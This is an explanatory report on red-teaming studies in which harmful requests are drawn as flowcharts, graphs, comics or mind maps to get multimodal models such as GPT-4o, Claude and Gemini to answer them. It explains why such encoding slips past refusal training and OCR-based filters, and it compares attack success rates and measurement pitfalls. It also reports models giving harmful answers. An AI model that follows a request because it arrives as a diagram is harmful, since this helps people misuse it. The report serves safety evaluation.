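# How GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and other frontier models refuse harmful requests drawn as diagrams

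## What does it mean to put a request into the structure of an image?

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are examples, and people use them to read screenshots, charts, forms and diagrams. The companies train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or writing malware, and the models usually do refuse when a user types one.

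A user can also put the request into a picture, either by writing it out in the image or by spreading it over the boxes and arrows of a flowchart. Structural encoding means carrying a request in the parts of a diagram and the links between them, so that no single sentence states it. Whether a model that refuses the typed request also refuses the drawn one depends partly on how the model takes in images.

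### How an image becomes tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text that the model represents as lists of numbers. An image has no such pieces, so the system has to make some. In the design that *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes as typical of current models, a vision encoder (a separate network for processing images) turns the picture into a series of number lists, usually one for each small square patch. A projector then converts these lists into the format of the language model's own tokens. If the image yields N visual tokens and the typed message yields M text tokens, the language model receives one sequence:

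[v₁, v₂, …, v_N, t₁, t₂, …, t_M]

Every layer of the language model then processes the whole sequence. *COMIC* (Oaphy, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions that some models instead feed the image in through cross-attention, extra connections inside the language model.

The encoder in Google's open model Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, 4,096 in all, and then averages neighbouring patches until 256 visual tokens remain, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token therefore corresponds to a square of 56 by 56 pixels. OpenAI has not published the architecture of GPT-4o, but its billing suggests that its models also work on patches. In OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 32 by 32 patches and costs the same as 1,229 text tokens.

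Each visual token carries information about its patch's position, so the sequence approximately preserves a diagram's layout. *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026) counts this as an advantage because a layout can express relations that are hard to put into a line of text. But the sequence doesn't explicitly encode that box A leads to box B. The model has to infer this from patches that contain pieces of lines and lettering.

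The grid also divides every image the same way, whatever the image shows. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) points out that a fixed patch can mix unrelated contents, and that squeezing an image into too few tokens loses detail. Both problems are likely to affect a thin arrow next to a box. Outside testers found errors consistent with this in GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely released model with image input. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the model sometimes merged two labels that were close together, missed characters and symbols, and failed to recognise spatial locations.

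The gist of a picture may reach the language model even when the exact wording does not. In *Seeing the Threat*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) gave the open model LLaVA a picture of written words, which it could not transcribe correctly. They then looked up the vocabulary entries closest to the model's visual tokens and found fragments such as "method" and "illegal" among them. This is a rough way of looking inside a model, and the published illustration shows only one image.

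### Refusal training and the filters around a model

A language model first learns only to continue text. Developers then fine-tune it, largely on examples of good answers and on human judgements about which of two answers is better. During this stage, refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, using examples that pair such requests with the refusal the developer wants.

Most of these examples have been text, mainly because the language model came first. Ren and colleagues report that the early open models LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6 got their safe behaviour almost entirely from the underlying language model, and that their builders did little about safety when they attached the vision encoder. Later open models, including Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen 2.5 VL, did get some safety training after the two parts were joined. But Ren and colleagues judge the existing collections of image-and-text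 safety examples to be limited in size and coverage.

Training data for ordinary image tasks are far more plentiful, and they train the model to comply. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes visual instruction tuning, in which developers fine-tune a model on pairs of images and text so that it follows instructions about pictures. Unless someone adds refusals, these pairs contain only examples of compliance.

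To train GPT-4V to refuse harmful requests that include images, OpenAI took its text-only refusal examples, replaced some of the words with pictures, and had people remove the poor results. After this training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's internal evaluation. However, the pictures in the training examples replaced only single words or phrases, so a typed sentence still connected the parts of the request, unlike in a flowchart. Developers do not usually publish how much of the refusal data for their current models contains images, let alone diagrams.

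A refusal can also come from filters that the provider puts around the model. An input filter can block a request before the model answers, and an output filter can check the answer before the user gets it. With GPT-4V, OpenAI ran uploaded images through optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts written words from pictures, and scored the extracted text with the same kind of moderation tool it used on typed messages. Oaphy and colleagues describe other arrangements, such as a single classifier that scores the text and image together, or a program that captions the image and checks the caption.

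These filters should differ in how well they handle diagrams. OCR extracts a flowchart's labels as loose phrases and drops the arrows, so a text filter that relies on it receives less information than the model does. Output filtering is easier because the answer is ordinary text, whatever form the request took, but it happens only after the model has complied.

Somebody who tests GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini from outside often cannot tell which layer of the system produced an answer or a refusal. OpenAI's own reporting sometimes combines the layers too. When OpenAI tested GPT-4V on screenshots of written requests, it reached its internal target of a 100% refusal rate, which the OpenAI card attributes to the model's training and a separate refusal system together. The *GPT-4o System Card* also lists product-level monitoring and enforcement alongside training. So a published refusal rate for a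 commercial model normally describes the whole system at the time of the test.

### Three ways an image can carry a request

The instructions for making a pot of tea could be written as one sentence: "Boil water, put tea leaves in the pot, pour the water over them and wait four minutes; if the tea is too weak, wait another minute and taste again; then fill the cup."

Rendered text is a picture of the written request, with no diagram around it. It keeps every word in order, so good OCR software could recover the whole request. The only change is that the model receives the letters as image patches.

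A photograph paired with a question divides the request differently. If a user sends a photograph of a teapot and types "How do I use this?", the picture supplies the subject and the text supplies the question. The picture contains no procedure, so the model has to produce one from what it learned in training.

With structural encoding the tea instructions become a flowchart. Six boxes read "Boil water", "Leaves in pot", "Pour water in", "Wait 4 minutes", "Wait 1 minute" and "Fill cup", and a diamond reads "Strong enough?" Arrows connect the first four boxes in a row and lead on to the diamond. From there an arrow marked "yes" goes to the cup, while an arrow marked "no" goes to the one-minute wait, which has its own arrow back to the diamond. The information from the sentence is all still present, but it has moved:

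| What a reader needs | Where the sentence has it | Where the flowchart has it |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | Nouns such as "water", "tea leaves" | Labels |
| The action at each step | Verbs such as "boil", "pour" | Labels |
| The order of the steps | Word order, "then" | Arrows |
| The condition | "if the tea is too weak" | The diamond's label and the two arrows that leave it |
| The repetition | "taste again" | The arrow that leads back |

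If we erase the arrows from the chart, the seven labels still show that it is about tea, but they could go in 5,040 different orders, and a reader would need to know about tea to choose the right one. If we erase the labels instead, the arrows show a procedure with one check and one loop, which might describe making tea, filing a tax return or updating software. Since the arrows don't indicate a subject, it is hard to see how a model could refuse a request because of them alone. Whatever makes a drawn request recognisably harmful has to come from the labels, the typed message that accompanies the image, or what the model understands from the labels, message and arrows together.

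Nearly all real diagrams contain some text, so the categories overlap. The tea chart would be rendered text with a border if one box held the entire sentence, and closer to a set of photographs if the boxes held small drawings of a kettle and a cup. Researchers classify diagrams in different ways. Ren and colleagues group diagrams and flowcharts with rendered text because the image holds the harmful content in both. Oaphy and colleagues treat diagrams as an extension of rendered text in which the model has to infer the intent from composition and layout.

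*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sorts images by how openly they show what the user wants, whatever their form. The scale runs from images with written words that state a malicious purpose to images that look entirely neutral and become harmful only in combination with the typed text. Two flowcharts could be far apart on this scale, depending on their labels. A description of a test therefore needs to include how much of the request a person could have picked up from the labels alone, not just that the model was shown a flowchart.

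### Refusal rate and attack success rate

Studies in this field mostly report two numbers. Suppose that a researcher sends a model n harmful requests, that the model openly declines r of them, and that it gives a harmful answer to h of them. Then

refusal rate = r / n

attack success rate (ASR) = h / n

Each study sets its own rule for what counts as harmful. There may be thousands of answers to label, so studies often use a judge model, another language model that marks each answer as refused, harmful or neither.

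The two rates don't have to add up to 100%, because a model can also misread the image, talk about something else, or give a relevant but harmless answer. The table below uses invented figures for two models that received the same 100 harmful requests.

| Outcome (invented figures) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Openly declined | 60 | 30 |
| Harmful answer | 25 | 25 |
| Misread the image or answered off the subject | 5 | 35 |
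| Harmless answer on the subject | 10 | 10 |
| **Refusal rate** | **60%** | **30%** |
| **ASR** | **25%** | **25%** |

The two models have the same ASR, but much of Model B's result comes from misreading images, and a better vision encoder might turn many of its 35 misreadings into harmful answers. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports a refusal rate alongside ASR for this reason. Some of the open models it tested seemed safe because they misread the words in the picture, or because they described the image when the user had asked for advice. One of them, IDEFICS, seemed safe because its output had nothing to do with the question.

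The opposite mistake is to count every answer that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, so that ASR equals 100% minus the refusal rate. Ren and colleagues found this shortcut in many earlier studies. Applied to the invented table, it gives Model A an ASR of 40% and Model B an ASR of 70%, although both gave 25 harmful answers. Ren and colleagues add a third category for answers that neither refuse nor follow the request, so the three shares add up to 100%.

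Across the four sets of image requests, Llama 3.2 Vision refused 20% in some form, gave harmful answers to 4%, and did not follow the request in the other 76%. The shortcut would have put its ASR at 80% rather than 4%. Even the better scheme depends on judgment, because many of the answers in that 76% were stock replies in which the model declined to identify a person, and another researcher might well have labelled them refusals.

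Recent figures from stronger models show a smaller gap. Shi and colleagues tested 17 models on 3,801 pairs of images and text, most of them not diagrams. Claude 4 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, refused 75.86% of the requests and gave harmful content in 11.87% of its answers, so at least 12% of its answers neither refused nor gave harmful content. Two models can also differ much more on one measure than on the other. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 71.91% of the requests and Gemini 3 Pro refused 64.13%, but o4-mini gave harmful content in 15.32% of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 34.42%.

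Some responses that are neither refusals nor harmful are deliberate safe completions, which answer the harmless part of a request and leave out the harmful part. Ren and colleagues note that commercial models are meant to give this kind of limited help, particularly in law, medicine and finance, where many academic tests still expect a flat refusal. A model that replaces refusals with safe completions will have a lower refusal rate with no rise in harm. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Neither the refusal rate nor the harm rate measures it, because both are calculated only from harmful requests.

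### The first tests

Systematic testing began with the simpler kinds of image. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran et al., 2023) tested rendered text on six open models and reported an average attack success rate (ASR) of 82.5%.

In *MM-SafetyBench*, from the same month, Liu and colleagues tested 12 open models on 5,040 pairs of pictures and questions in 13 categories. Their most detailed results are for the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5. Its ASR averaged 41% on typed questions alone, 45% when a computer-generated picture of the subject was added, and about 72% when the picture contained written words.

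The averages need care because five of the 13 categories concern politics or professional advice, where the model already "failed" on at least 79% of typed questions, often by giving legal or health information without a disclaimer. But the pattern also holds for illegal activity, where the model failed on 5% of typed questions, 23% of those with a picture of the subject and 79% of those with a picture containing words. In that early model, at least, a picture of the subject weakened refusal much less than a picture with words in it.

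In *Image-to-Text Logic Jailbreak*, Zou, Li and Chen (2024) presented what they describe as the first dataset for testing model safety with flowcharts. They tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o and five open models, and both commercial models answered most of the requests in the hand-drawn flowcharts.

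## How often do GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answer harmful requests drawn as diagrams?

Three studies have tested commercial models on flowcharts or similar graphs, and they report very different rates of harmful answers. For GPT-4o, the attack success rate (ASR) ranges from about 20% to 93%. Only two of the studies include Claude and Gemini.

### Flowcharts and graphs

The oldest figures come from a July 2024 paper by Zou and colleagues and are now mainly of historical interest. Two doctoral students drew a flowchart for each of 70 requests from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 92.8% of these flowcharts and GPT-4V to 70.0%, according to a small classifier trained on human judgements. When an image generator drew flowcharts for all 520 requests, the rates were only 19.6% for GPT-4o and 30.9% for GPT-4V.

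The 450 additional requests don't explain the fall. On the machine-drawn charts for the original 70 requests, GPT-4o's ASR was 17.1%, so its harmful answers fell from 65 to 12 when only the drawing changed. Zou and colleagues also had GPT-4V score how well each image matched its request, and the machine-drawn charts scored much lower, so the models probably couldn't tell what many of them were about. The study gives no refusal rate, so the low figures aren't evidence that either model recognised the requests and declined them. GPT-4o had a higher ASR than GPT-4V on the hand-made charts but a lower one on the machine-drawn charts.

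In *FC-Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models from all three providers. They drew each of 50 AdvBench requests as a flowchart in three layouts and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. An attack counted as successful if at least one of a request's three flowcharts got a harmful answer. The ASR was 94% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 30% for GPT-4o, 10% for GPT-4o mini and 4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three open models had ASRs between 90% and 92%. When the researchers typed the same requests, no commercial model had an ASR above 2%.

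Every model has a higher attack success rate (ASR) when the best of three charts is counted than when only one is used. With one layout at a time, Gemini's ASR was between 74% and 80%, GPT-4o's between 8% and 24%, and Claude's between 0% and 4%. These three models rank in the same order either way.

*StructBreak* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) reported much higher rates. It drew 100 requests as dense graphs, allowed up to three tries at each, and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. The attack success rate was 97% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 95% for GPT-5, 93% for GPT-4o, 90% for GPT-5-mini and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4, which some papers call Claude 4 Sonnet.

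Some of those successes are not very alarming, because three of the ten categories of requests are legal, financial and health advice, which models ordinarily give. Luo and colleagues took ten requests from each category of SafeBench, the collection that Gong and colleagues compiled for *FigStep*. The advice requests may be why the commercial models had an ASR of 26% to 33% even when the researchers typed the requests. But they can't account for the main result, because if all 30 succeeded as graphs, the ASR on the other 70 requests would be about 96% for Gemini and 74% for Claude.

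The researchers also screened the graphs before the main test and kept those that had already led a screening model to give a harmful answer. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were two of the three screening models, so their rates of 93% and 95% are probably higher than they would have been on a fresh set of graphs. Claude and Gemini weren't used for screening, which may have helped Claude somewhat in the comparison but evidently didn't help Gemini.

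The models rarely declined openly. In a sample of 50 answers per model, the judge model labeled none of the answers from GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini as refusals, compared with 2% from GPT-5 and 6% from GPT-5-mini. Human reviewers who checked the same answers found no refusals.

Claude's ASR in the sample was 80%. The attack failed in the other ten of its 50 answers, but none of those ten was a refusal. Most of them contained nothing that broke the safety rules. Luo and colleagues attribute Claude's lower ASR to stronger safety constraints. They may be right, but if so, the constraints changed what Claude wrote rather than making it refuse. The ten answers could be safe completions, but Claude may also have misread the graph in some of them, and the published figures don't separate the two.

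The table below lists results from the three studies. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the table gives the dated version wherever the researchers reported one. The last column shows a 95% confidence interval, calculated for this report from the papers' counts using Wilson's method. The interval accounts for chance in which requests were sampled, but not for differences in how the studies drew their diagrams or judged the answers.

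| Study | Model and version | Requests | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, hand-made charts | GPT-4o, undated | 70 | 92.8% | 84–97% |
| | GPT-4V, undated | 70 | 70.0% | 58–79% |
| Zou and colleagues, machine-drawn charts | GPT-4o, undated | 520 | 19.6% | 16–23% |
| | GPT-4V, undated | 520 | 30.9% | 27–35% |
| Zhang, Sun and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash, undated | 50 | 94% | 84–98% |
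| | GPT-4o, 2024-08-06 | 50 | 30% | 19–44% |
| | GPT-4o mini, 2024-07-18 | 50 | 10% | 4–21% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024-06-20 | 50 | 4% | 1–13% |
| Luo and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, undated | 100 | 97% | 92–99% |
| | GPT-5, 2025-08-07 | 100 | 95% | 89–98% |
| | GPT-4o, 2024-11-20 | 100 | 93% | 86–97% |
| | GPT-5-mini, 2025-08-07 | 100 | 90% | 83–94% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4, undated | 100 | 82% | 73–88% |

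### How firm is the order?

In both studies that cover all three providers, Claude has the lowest ASR and Gemini the highest. Their intervals don't overlap in either study, so the difference is too large to be luck. The middle of the ranking is much less certain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered three fewer requests out of 50 than GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered two more out of 100 than GPT-5. A different sample of requests could easily have reversed either result.

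GPT-4o's ASR was 30% in one study and 93% in the other, although the two versions were only about three months apart. Claude's lead also changed a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ASR was 90 percentage points below Gemini's and 26 below GPT-4o's, but Claude Sonnet 4's was only 15 below Gemini's and 11 below GPT-4o's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never gave a harmful answer to a flowchart, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave one to four requests in five and still did better than its competitors.

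The ranking of Claude and GPT-4o depended on details of the images. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tested five altered versions of their flowcharts. Across these, Claude's attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 8% to 28%, and GPT-4o's from 24% to 30%. In one version, Claude's ASR was slightly higher than GPT-4o's, at 26% against 24%. Gemini's was at least 90% in every version.

Luo and colleagues also tried altered graphs on a subset of 50 requests. One alteration raised Claude's ASR from 80% to 100% but lowered GPT-5's from 98% to 84% and Gemini's from 100% to 96%, which gave Claude the highest ASR of the six models. Claude's lower rate in the main test therefore seems to depend partly on the particular graphs used.

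These figures may compare individual models rather than providers. Each study tested one Gemini model, a Flash model from Google's faster and cheaper line, while the Claude model was a Sonnet, the middle of Anthropic's range. Model size may not explain Gemini's poor results, since GPT-4o mini had a lower ASR than GPT-4o, and GPT-5-mini had a slightly lower one than GPT-5.

### Does Gemini stay highest with other kinds of picture?

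There is fairly clear evidence that harmful requests drawn as comics can get harmful answers, at least from OpenAI's models. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) tested 20 models on 200 harmful requests placed in short three-panel comics. Six of the models were commercial, three from Google and three from OpenAI, and none was a Claude model. Many requests appeared in several comics, and in the main result a request counts as a success if any of its comics got a harmful answer.

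On that measure, the three Gemini models had almost identical ASRs, with 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's models had far lower ASRs, at 18.5% for GPT-5 mini, 31.5% for GPT-5 and 39% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI's smallest model again had the lowest ASR of its family. The similar results for Flash and Pro make it unlikely that Gemini's high ASR in the flowchart studies was limited to the Flash line.

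As with the flowcharts, the best-of-several rule raises the totals. When each kind of comic was counted separately, Gemini 2.5 Flash's ASR ranged from 26% to 75% and GPT-5.1's from 2.5% to 26%. Compared with human labels on the harmful requests, the automatic judges flagged about 10% of harmless answers as harmful and missed about 18% of harmful ones. Errors of this size could change a model's ASR somewhat, but they could hardly produce a gap of 50 points.

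Part of the gap exists before any image enters. When Tan and colleagues typed the requests as plain text, the Gemini models had an ASR between 14.5% and 29%, and the OpenAI models between 4.5% and 8.5%. So the Gemini models already complied with more of these requests, and the comics widened a difference that was there in text. (The same researchers found that a story told only in words can have much of the effect of a comic, so the result isn't purely about images.)

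Results for mind maps and tables are less consistent. In *Models as Lego Builders*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and two Gemini models, but again not Claude. They tried 216 requests from AdvBench-M, a variant of AdvBench, and 350 from SafeBench, with one attempt per request. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to identify harmful answers.

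| ASR reported by Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind maps, AdvBench-M | 69.0% | 69.9% | 52.3% |
| Tables, AdvBench-M | 69.0% | 73.6% | 49.1% |
| Mind maps, SafeBench | 56.0% | 67.7% | 50.9% |
| Tables, SafeBench | 55.7% | 60.0% | 54.0% |

GPT-4o falls between the two Gemini models in every row. On AdvBench-M it does about the same as the older one and about 17 to 20 points worse than the newer one. This is the only clear case here of an OpenAI model doing worse than a contemporary Gemini model. The three are closer together on SafeBench, where GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash differ by less than two points with tables. The models ranked in the same order on a third type of chart in the study.

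The ranking also depends on the measure. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score how harmful each answer was, from 0 to 10. On the AdvBench-M mind maps, GPT-4o had the higher ASR, meaning the classifier called its answers harmful more often, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had the higher average harm score, 6.1 compared with 5.3. On the other three rows, the two models' scores are within 0.2 of each other.

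GPT-4o seems to have been especially vulnerable to these diagrams. On the SafeBench requests, it had a lower ASR than either Gemini model with all five older kinds of attack image in the study, including rendered text. With the mind maps and tables, its ASR was no lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's. A low ASR on rendered text is therefore not a good guide to how a model will do on diagrams.

Open refusals were again rare. On a sample of 70 requests, GPT-4o refused 7.1% and gave harmful answers to 65.7%. About 27% of its responses were neither refusals nor harmful, a larger share than in Claude's answers to the dense graphs.

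### Does Claude stay lowest?

As with flowcharts, earlier Claude models had a lower ASR than GPT-4o on images that aren't diagrams. In *IDEATOR*, a paper for the 2025 ICCV conference on computer vision, Wang, Li and colleagues built a collection of 3,654 harmful pairs of images and text. The pictures are generated scenes, and the text carries much of the request. On the harder part of the collection, GPT-4o's ASR was 46.31% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 19.65%, which is about five times Claude's figure for flowcharts.

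Zhang, Sun and colleagues also ran five earlier kinds of attack image on the same 50 requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest or joint lowest ASR of the four commercial models on all five, and never exceeded 2%. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest ASR on three of them but tied with Claude for the lowest on the other two. In a broader test by Shi and colleagues, which mostly used images other than diagrams, Claude 4 Sonnet also gave fewer harmful answers than o4-mini and many fewer than Gemini 3 Pro.

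Technical drawings are an exception to this pattern. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, studied requests that a model cannot fulfil without information from a picture, such as a floor plan or circuit diagram. The flowcharts, by contrast, restate requests that someone could have typed. With a technical drawing, the model also has to work out how the parts relate to each other.

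The test set had 320 pairs of images and requests in 15 categories. An answer counted as harmful only if it gave specific instructions based on what the drawing showed, a stricter rule than most of the other studies used. The study compared seven ways of making the requests. The table covers the plainest, a direct request with the drawing, and the most effective, a conversation of up to ten turns that an automated attacker planned in advance.

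| ASR reported by Zhang, Ge and colleagues | Direct request | Planned conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.7% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4% | 46.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest ASR in the planned conversations (right-hand column), but it leads Gemini by only eight requests out of 320, which is best treated as a tie. Even a tie with Gemini is very different from the flowchart results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had the highest ASR of these five models in four of the other six conditions. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a lower ASR than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all seven conditions.

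The judge model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models tested. It is hard to see why it would judge its own answers especially harshly. Other judge models agreed with its verdicts more than 97% of the time, and human annotators agreed with 92.3% of its safety verdicts in a sample of 400 conversations.

The automated attacker complicates the comparison more seriously, because Zhang, Ge and colleagues trained it by trial and error against a model before the test. Its ASR on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 46.3% when it had been trained against Claude, but 29.7% when it had been trained against an open model. The comparison between providers therefore depends partly on how much the attacker learned from each one's model. This can't fully explain Claude's position, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did worst with rendered text, which involved no such training. Its ASR there was 24.4%, compared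 with 11.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The direct requests, which openly ask a harmful question about a real drawing, are perhaps closer to what an ordinary user would send. Every commercial model gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of them. Gemini had the highest rate, with 31 harmful answers, and GPT-5 the lowest, with two, so the differences are small in absolute terms. GPT-4o ranked between the two Claude models.

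These comparisons only partly support a ranking. Gemini models usually had a higher ASR than OpenAI's, with mind maps and tables the main exception. Claude models up to Claude Sonnet 4 had a lower ASR than their competitors in the main tests of flowcharts and graphs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears only in the study of technical drawings, where it did no better than Gemini. OpenAI's models are the hardest to rank. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 95% of the requests drawn as dense graphs, 31.5% of those placed in comics and at most 13.8% of those about technical drawings, where it was the safest model in all seven conditions.

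## Why do studies of the same model disagree?

GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 30% of the requests that Zhang, Sun and colleagues drew as flowcharts, and to 93% of those that Luo and colleagues drew as dense graphs. The two teams' results also differed widely when they presented their requests in other forms, so the type of diagram may not fully explain the gap.

| GPT-4o's ASR | Zhang, Sun and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Difference |
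|---|---|---|---|
| Typed requests | 0% | 30% | 30 points |
| Rendered text, *FigStep* method | 2% | 45% | 43 points |
| Pictures paired with text, *MM-SafetyBench* method | 0% | 61% | 61 points |
| Diagrams | 30% | 93% | 63 points |

The teams may have applied the two older methods somewhat differently, so the middle rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, the ASR for pictures paired with text differs between the studies almost as much as the ASR for diagrams. Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from factors that affect all four rows, such as the choice of requests, the counting rule, the judge model and the version of GPT-4o. The drawings and how the researchers selected them can only affect the last row.

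### How many chances does each request get?

GPT-4o's 30% is the share of requests for which the model gave a harmful answer to at least one of three flowcharts, each in a different layout. It gave harmful answers to 4 of the 50 vertical flowcharts (8%), and to 12 and 7 of the 50 in the other two layouts. Those 23 harmful answers came from 15% of the 150 flowcharts, but they covered 15 of the 50 requests, which is 30%.

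If a request has a chance p of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

The chance that at least one of K tries succeeds grows quickly with K. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They chose 392 because of a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model. The attacks had attack success rates of 89% and 31%, but the 89% came from the best of 392 answers to each request and the 31% from a single answer.

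Luo and colleagues also gave each graph up to three tries, so the counting rule inflates both figures and can't explain much of the difference between them. If 93% of requests succeed within three independent tries, the average chance of success per try must be at least 59%, which is still far above 15%.

Luo and colleagues made three versions of each graph, one for each model they used for screening, but they don't say which version they then gave the six tested models. If a request counted as a success when any version worked, it had nine chances, and the minimum success rate per try falls to 26%. The number of tries would then matter much more.

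### Which images reach the test?

Luo and colleagues screened their graphs on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. When a graph failed to get a harmful answer from its screening model, their software revised it and tried again, up to a fixed number of rounds. According to the main text, only graphs that eventually succeeded went into the test, but the algorithm in the appendix adds the last version of each graph whether or not it succeeded.

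If the main text is right, the method itself partly produces these three models' high scores, which may fall short of 100% partly because a model doesn't answer the same way every time. The effect is weaker if the algorithm is right, but the software still adapted the graphs to these models.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the model under test, from transfer attacks, developed on a different model. The dense graphs were a transfer attack on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini.

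Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 30% and 93% for GPT-4o, because the ASR was also 97% for Gemini and 90% for GPT-5-mini, which weren't used in the screening. However, graphs that pass screening on three strong models are likely to work better than average on other models too. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, by contrast, didn't revise a flowchart after a refusal. The closest equivalent in Luo and colleagues' study would be the success rate of the first drafts, which they don't report.

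The choice of images can make this much difference. In the 2024 study by Zou and colleagues, GPT-4o's ASR on the same 70 requests was 76 points higher with hand-made flowcharts than with machine-drawn ones. That gap is larger than the one between the two later studies.

### What do the requests ask for?

The two studies used different sets of requests. In the graph study, 30 of the 100 requests are for legal, financial or health advice, such as a remedy for high blood pressure or how to rebalance a retirement account. When Ren and colleagues left out these requests, the attack success rate against the four open models they tested fell.

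GPT-4o's 30% is exactly what a model could score by answering all of the typed advice requests and declining everything else. We can only infer that GPT-4o did this, because Luo and colleagues don't break down the typed results by category. GPT-5 scored 33%, so it must have given at least three harmful answers to other kinds of request. In the comic study, Tan and colleagues used different collections of requests and measured an ASR of only 4.5% for GPT-5 when the requests were typed.

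Luo and colleagues publish results by category for the graphs, but only for three models. For those models, readers can recompute the attack success rate without the requests for advice.

| ASR on dense graphs | All 100 requests | 30 advice requests | Other 70 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Claude | 82% | 93.3% | 77.1% |

The Claude model appears as "Claude-3.5" in the category table but as "Claude 4 Sonnet" or "Claude Sonnet 4" elsewhere in the paper. The model's 82% total in that table matches the main result, so the "Claude-3.5" label is most likely a mistake.

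Leaving out the advice requests lowers the three rates by only two to five points, so these requests explain very little of the gap between the two diagram results. They may explain all of the gap for GPT-4o's typed requests, but at most part of it for the older image types. Even if all 30 advice requests succeeded with those image types, GPT-4o's ASR on the other 70 would be 21% for rendered text and 44% for pictures paired with text, compared with 2% and 0% in the flowchart study.

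The mix of categories also affects the comparison between models. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 11 more graphs than Claude, and four of those 11 were among the ten requests for hate speech. Claude's ASR ranged from 30% for adult content to 100% for privacy violations, legal opinions and financial advice. The gap between the two models would have been wider in a collection with more hate speech and narrower in one with more privacy requests.

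Doubtful requests are common in other test collections too. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of text attacks. Models in that comparison had answered between 31% and 52% of these requests as typed. Ten of the requests concerned political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten, and considered seven borderline and two clearly allowed.

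### Who decides that an answer is harmful?

Zou and colleagues judged answers with a small classifier based on the language model RoBERTa, while Zhang, Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o and Luo and colleagues used GPT-5. In the two later studies, a model therefore also judged its own answers. The judges followed different rules as well. Luo and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if it contained no refusal, broke the safety rules and dealt with the original request, and they gave the judge separate rules for each category. Zhang, Sun and colleagues reused instructions from an earlier study of attacks on text models.

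Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's mistakes affect the result. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, t the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then on average

measured ASR = tα + f(1 − α)

Suppose that two models both give harmful answers half the time, and that the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. If it flags 76% of the first model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, the measured ASR is 46%. If it flags 90% of the second model's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, the measured ASR is 60%. The second model looks 14 points worse, even though the two are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

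Similarly, Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

For judge error alone to turn a true rate of 93% into a measured 30%, the judge would have had to miss at least 68% of the harmful answers. Tan and colleagues found much smaller errors on harmful requests. If a judge missed 18% of harmful answers and flagged 10% of harmless ones, a true rate of 93% would be measured as 77%. A different definition of harm could have a larger effect, for example if one judge counts only answers with usable detail as harmful and another also counts general outlines. Neither study reports running its judge on the other's answers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

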